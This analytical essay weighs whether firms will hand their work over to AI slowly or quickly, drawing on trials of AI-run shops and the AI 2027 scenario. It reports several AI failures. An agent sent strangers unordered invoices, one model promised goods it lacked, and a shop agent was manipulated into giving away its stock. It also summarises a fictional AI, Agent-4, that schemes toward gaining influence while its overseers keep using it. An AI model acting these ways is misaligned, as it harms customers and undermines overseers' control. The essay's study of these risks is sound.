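Executives' accounts suggest that people still do most of this work. Brian Elliott, an executive at a workplace consulting firm, told Peck that AI had made writing code faster but had not sped up working out what to do with it. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, reported an influx of business from companies trying to decide how to use AI. If agents could already plan a reorganization on their own, fewer companies would pay consultants to do it. However, consultants may use agents themselves,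 and a board may hire consultants to have an outsider endorse an unpopular decision.

Peck also quotes the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to the company's growth. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in these documents, so this is weak evidence that the resistance will last. Still, Anthropic has more reason than most to believe that its agents could overcome this resistance.

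Some attempts to use AI agents outside software have gone badly. The writer Gwern's *'tech economics' directory* includes a 2026 article by Andon Labs about why one of Google's Gemini models lost money running a café, and a 2026 paper by Laban and colleagues titled *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Both concern abilities needed to reorganize an existing firm, though neither is about reorganization itself. An agent that can't run a café profitably is unlikely to design a better one, and it would be risky to let an agent that introduces errors when it edits documents write an insurer's claims rules. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

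### AI as a remote employee

These arguments assume that firms have to reorganize before AI can run their work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that they would hardly need to. Aschenbrenner expected AI that could join a company like a remote employee, reading its documents, using its software, messaging colleagues and working alone on long projects. Managers would already know how to use such a system from their experience managing people.

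Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the announcement of a talk that September, calls artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The forecast relied on trends in AI's abilities. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used for training was roughly tripling each year and that better methods were adding a similar gain. Together they would have the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power every year. Further gains would come from turning chatbots into agents.

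Aschenbrenner also argued that the value firms get from AI could rise suddenly, despite the history of slow adoption. Fitting a chatbot into a firm takes a lot of tedious work, and many firms might not finish it before AI can work like a remote employee. They could then benefit from AI without a long, gradual reorganization.

By late 2026, agents had replaced chatbots for much programming work, and in the Bun and GitHub projects they did what would have taken a team a year or more. Most other firms had gained little. This fits Aschenbrenner's forecast, since he expected the systems that came before the remote employee to be awkward to use, but it fits the slow-handover argument equally well. The forecast date is 2027, so it should soon be easier to judge between the two.

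Even in software, agents haven't quite behaved like new employees. Sumner had to give them separate copies of the code, limit how much memory they could use, assign reviewers and watch the results for most of 11 days. A new programmer wouldn't need any of that. But these arrangements took only days to set up, so a firm that needed something similar would have no reason to wait decades.

The main objection is that an AI worker that fits into the old organization leaves its limits in place, as electric motors did when factories attached them to their old line shafts. Suppose an insurer takes 12 days to pay for a damaged car. It waits 5 days for the repair shop's estimate, 3 for a manager's signature and 4 for the weekly payment run, while the adjuster's own work takes half an hour. Even if an AI adjuster did that work in one minute, the customer would still wait 12 days. To pay the next morning,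 the insurer would have to accept photographs instead of an estimate, drop the signature and make payments daily.

This is a good reason to expect disappointing productivity, but it doesn't imply that people will keep control. The insurer saves the adjuster's wages even if the customer waits as long as before, and that may be reason enough to use the AI. The insurer could then replace its managers and finance staff with AI, one job at a time, until AI made every decision within the same organizational structure, in which case premise 4 would be false for this insurer.

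Reorganizing might also be easier after the handover. If agents held every job, they would need no retraining and have no careers to protect, and they could adopt a new procedure overnight, as the copies of Claude did in the Bun project. The insurer would then have handed its work to AI before reorganizing, whereas the slow-handover argument assumes that reorganizing comes first.

Somebody still has to give the AI each of those roles. Firms seldom let new employees set the rules for paying claims, because managers want to see their work first. An AI system can build up a record faster than a person. If it decides 140,000 claims a year and an adjuster decides 2,000, it does almost six years of the adjuster's work in a month. That would be enough to judge how it handles claims for cracked windscreens and lost luggage. But a serious injury claim can take years to reach its final cost, however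 quickly the system decides it, and until then neither the insurer nor its regulator can be sure the decision was sound.

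## Whether new firms could replace those that do not reorganize

An insurer that never reorganizes could lose its customers to a new one built around AI. The new firm has no adjusters to retrain, no paper records to scan and no senior managers defending their departments. In the 1920s, someone building a new factory could likewise choose the electric design without abandoning a working mill. If enough business moves to such firms, handover could spread through the economy even if few existing firms change. The conclusion of the slow-handover argument could then be false even if all five of its premises are true of existing firms.

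BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* (2025) describes a hypothetical insurance executive who wakes up to news of an AI-only competitor. BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, admits that the topic is "still nascent and conceptual". How seriously to take this scenario depends on how quickly new firms can grow and whether AI can run a firm at all.

### How quickly new firms replace old ones

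New firms normally replace old ones slowly. In recent Census Bureau data, roughly 8 percent of American firms with employees are new each year, and slightly fewer close. But most new firms are tiny, and together they provide only about 2 percent of jobs in their first year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that about half of new businesses close within five years.

Suppose that AI ran every American firm founded from 2027 on, and that each year's new firms took 2 percent of sales from all existing firms. After n years, AI-run firms would have 1 − 0.98ⁿ of sales, and they would reach half after about 34 years. At 6 percent a year, they would reach half after about 11 years. Replacement would therefore take decades unless AI-run firms grew much faster than new firms usually do.

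Some industries have changed hands faster than that.

| Change | Measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing in New York | Uber's daily trips overtook those of yellow taxis | About 6 years (2011–17) |
| Film rental | From the founding of Netflix to the bankruptcy of Blockbuster, the largest chain of rental shops | 13 years (1997–2010) |
| Online shopping in the United States | From about 1 percent of retail sales to about 16 percent | 24 years (2000–24) |
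| Steelmaking in electric furnaces in the United States | From about 15 percent of output to about 47 percent | 30 years (1970–2000) |

Uber grew quickly partly because its drivers brought their own cars and didn't need the scarce permits that yellow taxis needed, whereas steelmakers had to build furnaces. These are famous successes, so they make replacement look faster than it usually is. Existing firms also made some of the changes themselves. For example, sales on Walmart's website count as online shopping. Still, new firms could plausibly transform an industry in under ten years if it needs little equipment.

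### Copying a whole organization

AI-run firms might grow unusually fast because they could copy themselves. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines companies in which AI does every job, including management. Today a growing firm has to find and train skilled people. If its best engineer were an AI system, the firm could make thousands of copies with the same skills, judgment and unwritten knowledge. It could also copy a whole team that already works well together. Copies of one chief executive could replace all of Google's middle managers, and what each copy learned could go back into a central model.

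Patel builds on the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why outstanding corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that corporations are made of people, so nobody can reproduce their culture and know-how exactly. An AI-run firm could be copied exactly, so if it did well, its owners could start a hundred more like it, and competition would select among whole organizations. Patel was 25 percent sure that such firms would work roughly like this, and was describing AI that can do basically anything a person can.

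Copying a firm would remove the part of the historical delay that came after someone had found a design that worked. Most factories, for example, took about twenty years to follow the first ones that gained from electric drive. A copy of a successful insurer would include its unwritten rules, which a rival imitating it can't see.

Suppose an AI-run insurer takes five years to become sound in one American state and then expands to the other 49, where getting a license takes a year. It could apply everywhere at once, copy its claims department 49 times, and finish in year six. An insurer that could hire and train enough adjusters for only seven states a year would finish in year 12. But copying would not shorten the first five years, and someone would still have to find an organization worth copying.

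Current models may not be good enough to staff new firms. Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. If a firm ran a thousand copies of one of these models, every copy would have the same faults.

### What happened when AI ran small businesses

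The longest-running trials come from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses. In *Project Vend* (2025), Andon Labs and Anthropic let a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a shop.

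For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius a customer database and a web browser, and showed it what each item had cost. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and made sales, while people approved its purchases and stocked the shelves. By December 2025, losing weeks had become rare, and the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. So although this firm had no old organization to convert, it still had to find out which routines worked, and people did much of that work.

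Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same underlying model and having the same blind spots. This is a problem for Patel's proposal, because in a firm staffed by copies, no copy is likely to notice an error the others miss. The two agents also nearly agreed to a contract for onions that a 1958 law forbids, and Claudius offered a staff member a security job at less than California's minimum wage.

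Anthropic's employees were a captive and sometimes forgiving market. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested a similar machine manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Businesses that had to attract the public did worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, and human baristas served customers. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. But Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of goods. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and sometimes ordered bread too late to make sandwiches. Andon Labs suspected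 that Mona lost track of old orders once they no longer fit within the text it could process at once.

Some of that spending was for setting up the café, so the first month was an unfair test. By November, setup costs no longer explained the poor results. On most days the café made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

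In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the strongest public models chose their own businesses, and all 15 companies they founded lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 for each business, a bank account, a way to take payments, web hosting, and the ability to create further agents. The models could not contact strangers to make sales, and had to deliver within 24 hours.

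| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. It spent about $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Gemini promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude's largest loss came from a funeral program printing business, which made two sales totaling $338 and lost $503. The business must therefore have spent about $420 per customer, while customers paid an average of $169. These losses exclude the cost of running the models.

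All 12 sales came through Google's advertisements. Of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements, 1.7 percent bought something, compared with typically about 4 percent for businesses run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more before the cost of filling the extra orders, which is close to Claude's total loss of $1,013. The trial therefore came closer to breaking even than 15 losses out of 15 suggest. Few human founders would have made a profit in 77 hours either, and the trial had none for comparison.

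Agents with fewer rules behaved worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The models earned nothing from customers and sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam. After reaching its email limit, one agent sent strangers invoices for $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would deliver the invoices itself. Bottleneck Labs stopped that agent and canceled the invoices.

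Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of about $15,500 over a simulated year of running a vending machine. A real business has to find customers and deal with people who ignore it, complain or cheat.

### What a new insurer would still need

Customers were the scarcest resource in these trials. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a phone app that was already on sale. It made several sound improvements to the code, then spent most of a day looking for a way to reach buyers. The app went from 61 to 66 users and earned no new revenue. An existing insurer, by contrast, has policyholders, many of whom renew without comparing prices.

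Capital limits an insurer more than a software company, because an insurer must be able to pay claims in a bad year. If regulators want $1 of capital for every $3 of yearly premiums, an AI-run insurer that grows from $30 million to $3 billion in premiums needs another $990 million, even if it can copy its staff cheaply. Investors might provide that money quickly to a firm with a good record, but a record of paying expensive injury claims takes years to build.

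Getting a license also takes time, and a regulator could refuse one to a company with no person accountable for its decisions. A new hospital or car plant would need buildings and machines as well, so new firms should replace existing ones more slowly in those industries than in insurance or accounting.

The old insurer also has two million claims files, which would help a newcomer learn which repair shops overcharge and which losses to expect. It has no reason to share them with a rival. Patel expects industry-specific knowledge and data to become a firm's main protection once anyone can copy skilled labor.

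A newcomer could avoid several of these limits by buying a struggling insurer. It would get the license, customers and files, and could move the policies to its own AI system as they came up for renewal. It wouldn't need to convert the old claims department, though it would have to keep some adjusters until they had settled the open claims. Existing insurers could similarly found an AI-run subsidiary and gradually move their customers to it.

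A small staff wouldn't show that AI runs a new firm. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, but people made its decisions. To find out whether AI runs a new insurer, one would have to ask who sets its claims rules and who can overrule them.

### AI in charge from the first day

At an existing insurer, handover usually includes a stage when people direct the AI and experienced adjusters can take the work back if it goes wrong. A new insurer may skip that stage. With no staff who have settled claims and no earlier decisions to compare with the AI's, its managers would find it harder to notice a bad rule and to replace the AI that wrote it.

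People still helped manage the AI-run businesses of 2026. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). People reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, 2026).

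Company law may keep people in such a role for some time. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first firms without human workers appear in 2032 as unsuccessful gimmicks with human boards. Over the following few years, many companies keep their boards but have effectively no human managers. Such a board might have little real control. Patel expects AI managers to know everything about the firm, while its shareholders know no more than they do today.

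Society could still go through a gradual stage even if individual firms did not. While AI-run insurers had, say, 5 percent of the market, a regulator could compare the claims they refused with those refused by insurers that still employed adjusters, and could limit the AI-run insurers' growth if their customers fared worse. That comparison would become harder as the older insurers closed.

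## Whether AI companies would hand over first, and how other firms would follow

The companies that develop AI may be the first firms to hand over to it. They have the strongest models before anyone else, and their main work is research that people already do on computers. In the best-known fast scenario, AI takes over research inside one such company in 2027 and begins to reorganize the rest of the economy in 2028. These are separate forecasts, because AI could transform the company that built it and still take decades to start running insurers and hospitals.

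### From one company to the whole economy

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains its models above all to help with AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. The table's last column compares how quickly OpenBrain improves its training methods with how quickly its researchers would do so without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Newest model | What AI does at OpenBrain | Speed of progress in methods |
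|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Helps researchers write code | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Works in teams under human researchers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does all the coding | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Does most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does research better than any person | 50 times |

Even in this scenario, bottlenecks slow AI progress. In March 2027, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet methods improve only four times as fast, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Better methods account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from increases in computing power, which continue at their usual rate. So when methods improve ten times as fast in June, overall AI progress is only about five times as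 fast.

The handover at OpenBrain happens gradually. By June, the copies have their own managers and divisions, and research would slow by half if all the people left. The company's leaders are wary of Agent-3's advice on strategy at first, but they accept more of it as the AI's short-term decisions turn out well. By September, OpenBrain's staff are about as involved in daily research as a board of directors is in running a company.

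In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best person at every intellectual task, in December 2027. In the version where nobody slows down, America and China then set up special economic zones, where AI plans new factories and governments waive most rules. People who have lost their jobs build the factories, following instructions that AI sends to their phones and glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month, and the robots help build more factories.

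Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for these breakthroughs, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long.

### The comparison with wartime factories

Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the Second World War, when car makers switched to building planes and tanks, as a precedent for the robot factories. They expect superintelligent AI to make such a change about five times as fast, a figure they call a reasonable but very uncertain guess in a footnote to *AI 2027*. American bomber production went from zero to one an hour in three years, according to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of a discussion of the scenario. At five times that speed, a similar increase would take about seven months, which would fit into 2028.

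The war is good evidence against part of premise 3. Without any AI, firms that had made cars for decades changed their products, their suppliers and much of their workforce within a few years. But the conditions were unusual. In February 1942, the American government stopped the production of civilian cars, so car makers could not keep their old factories running the way the owners of steam-powered mills had. The government was also a guaranteed customer and often covered manufacturers' costs. An insurer deciding whether to reorganize around AI has no such customer, and it can still earn money in the old way.

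Even with these advantages, some of the work was slow. Ford began building its Willow Run plant in Michigan in 1941, and the plant reached a bomber an hour in 1944, after Ford had put up the building, made the tools and trained the workers. AI could have shortened the design and the training, but crews would still have needed time for construction.

Making a million robots a month would take relatively little raw material. If each robot weighs 70 kilograms, a month's output would weigh 70,000 tons. American factories make about 10 million vehicles a year, or roughly 1.7 million tons a month, so the robots would weigh only 4 percent as much. Parts would be a bigger problem. If each robot needs 30 small motors with gears, the zones would need 30 million a month, and somebody would first have to build the factories to make them.

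Kokotajlo and colleagues also point out that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggest that an economy of robots might copy itself about as fast. But a car factory can't make another car factory. It depends on steel mills, chip plants and machine-tool makers, which would all have to double too. In the scenario, the zones get around this at first by buying what they need from the ordinary economy.

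The war is a precedent for reorganizing quickly, but not for handover, because people still ran the converted factories. It also suggests the speed of the second step would depend heavily on governments. In *AI 2027*, governments waive the rules because each side fears the other's weapons. Without that fear, the zones might have to wait for building permits and environmental reviews.

### Why AI companies could move first

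An AI company's research department has few of the obstacles that delayed electric factories and automatic telephones.

| Source of delay | An existing insurer | An AI company's research department |
|---|---|---|
| Old records and equipment | Scanned letters, old software, repair shops with their own systems | Code and data already on the company's computers |
| Fixing what the AI does badly | Staff report problems to a supplier | The people who use the model can retrain it |
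| Getting consent | Regulator, repair shops and customers | Mostly the company's own managers |
| Learning whether a decision was right | Years, for a serious injury claim | Often hours or weeks, for an experiment |

AI companies also have the strongest motive to hand work over to AI. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and that automating other jobs matters mainly as a way to raise money. An insurer that automates its claims department saves wages, while an AI company that automates its research gets a better system for doing further research.

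By 2026, AI companies had handed over much of their coding to AI. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI, and increasingly had it write the tests and check the code too. The people Clark met are not a random sample, but his claim fits how Anthropic rewrote Bun.

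The main remaining obstacle is computing power, because testing a new way of training a large model requires many experiments, some of which take weeks on thousands of chips. AI companies also have lawyers, sales teams and construction projects, which they may hand over no faster than other firms do. The expectation that AI companies would hand over first therefore applies mainly to their research departments.

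### Tests of AI as a researcher

Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI automates each one. In tests up to mid-2026, AI was good at carrying out experiments and at raising a score that a computer could check, but poor at judging which ideas deserved more work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had written but not yet published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's usual data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run Claude Opus 4.8, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 and the other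 a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, and rejected both.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Their judgment was much worse. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and found many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes.

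Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who forecast a slow handover, helped run the study, though the scores were so low that slightly friendlier reviewers would hardly have changed the result. A more serious limitation, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody outside AI companies knows how much the companies' progress depends on open-ended questions like these. Much of that progress may come from trying many changes and keeping those that raise a score.

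AI has done much better at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. The agents had a fixed score to improve, and a computer could check every attempt automatically.

These results are consistent if raising a known score is a different skill from deciding what would count as a discovery. People at an AI company can set the questions while AI looks for improvements and runs the experiments, which could speed up research a great deal without a handover.

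### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

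*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that more computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

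These estimates are much less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The index mostly covers well-defined tasks, which are also the easiest for AI companies to train for. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80 percent figure.

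The AI Futures Project still considered this the most important evidence in months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly the result of counting 80 percent of the extra speed. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup this large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

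They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. But the company might still do best with both, so even this milestone doesn't imply a handover.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which put the milestone between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, including employees' reports of their own productivity, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The group's forecasts have also changed often. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario on the measures they could count, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. AI Futures Project's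 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates moved only slightly in August, before the large change in November.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that AI improves through both better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, and then assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally:

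M = √(W × C).

M is how many times as fast methods improve, W is how many times as fast researchers work, and C is how many times as much computing power they have for experiments. If C stays at 1, W must be the square of M, or between 4 and 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

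The formula is a simplification, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But if the calculation is roughly right, it supports both the case for a fast handover and the case for a slow one. A tenfold speedup in work within a few years would be extraordinary, but even in the kind of department best suited to AI, it would only double the pace of progress, because the researchers wouldn't also have ten times the computing power. An insurer whose adjusters became ten times as fast would still have to wait for repair shops and regulators, and it has even less control over them than an AI company has over its computing power.

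AI could partly get around this limit by choosing experiments better. If researchers could learn as much from half the computing power, C would in effect be 2, and methods would improve about 40 percent faster even if nobody worked faster. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate about such feedback rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would be the best way to improve the debate.

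### Would far more capable AI shorten every delay?

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as a shortage of chips, from limits on automating the economy, such as slow construction and regulation. If both kinds of limit are strong, AI improves a little, automates a few more industries, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to improve again. This cycle could take decades. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain avoids it by using better methods to reach superintelligence before the wider economy has changed much.

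The second step might be fast because such a system would help with every remaining delay at once. It could design factories that are quicker to build, guide untrained workers through each task, and find reforms that regulators would accept. Firms would also have much more to gain. An insurer might put up with a rule that costs it $1 million a year, but it would lobby hard to change one that costs it $1 billion. A fast second step would make premise 5 false, even if today's agents do little to speed up the reorganizing.

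But greater ability helps less where firms have to wait for something to happen. Suppose a medicine needs an eight-year trial. AI might find ten promising medicines instead of one, and a company could test all ten at once. Patients would eventually have many more treatments, but the first would still arrive after eight years. Even in *AI 2027*, new medicines get through the American drug regulator "excruciatingly" slowly.

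Public opposition could also grow as AI improves. In the scenario, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain by July 2027, and by October one in five names AI as the country's most important problem. The government presses ahead anyway because it fears losing to China. A different government might respond by requiring a person to approve AI's decisions in insurance, medicine and banking.

### Two groups of firms at different speeds

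The fast and slow forecasts can both be right if they describe different firms. AI companies might hand over their research to AI by 2030, because they control the work and learn quickly whether it succeeded. Software companies could follow within a few years. Insurers, hospitals and builders might take until the 2040s or later, because they need consent, evidence or new buildings.

National statistics would barely show a handover at the leading AI companies. If those companies together employed 50,000 people, that would be about 0.03 percent of the roughly 160 million people on American payrolls. A survey that counts every business equally would miss it almost entirely. The finding that most firms had gained little from AI by 2026 is therefore evidence about other firms, and is only very weak evidence about whether an AI company is about to hand over its research.

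The gap between the groups could widen if AI companies keep their best systems to themselves, because an insurer, for example, can't begin to reorganize around a system it isn't allowed to use. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 for four months before it sells a smaller version. A company might wait longer for safety reasons, or because using the system for research is worth more than selling it.

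The gap could also close quickly if AI companies founded or bought their own insurers instead of waiting for existing ones to change. So the gap is most likely to last where a newcomer would need the same permits, trials and buildings as existing firms.

### A risk that would not wait for other firms

A slow handover gives people time to notice mistakes while they can still correct them, but only at firms that hand over slowly. If an AI company hands its research to a system with the wrong goals, it doesn't get more time to notice and correct the mistake just because hospitals still employ people to read X-rays.

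In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, which OpenBrain did not intend, and it sets out to design a successor that will serve those goals. OpenBrain's safety team finds suspicious evidence, but a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using the system. This happens by October 2027, before most other firms have changed much. Lifland and colleagues don't think real AI companies are on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals. They also worry that China could probably steal the method for training one.

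The warning signs would be hard for outsiders to see. A regulator can compare the claims one insurer refuses with those others refuse, but there are only a few leading AI companies to compare, and they have commercial reasons to keep their research secret. METR had far more access to Anthropic than a regulator normally would, and still couldn't publish most of its best evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

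A slow second step would still offer some protection. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't move against people until 2030, when robots can do the physical work it needs. If factories took twenty years to build those robots, AI would depend on people for much longer, and people might discover the problem in time. The delay would help less against a system that can do harm over the internet, for example by attacking other computers. It also helps only if somebody notices the problem and can still act. In the scenario, people probably lose their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the first special economic zone opens.
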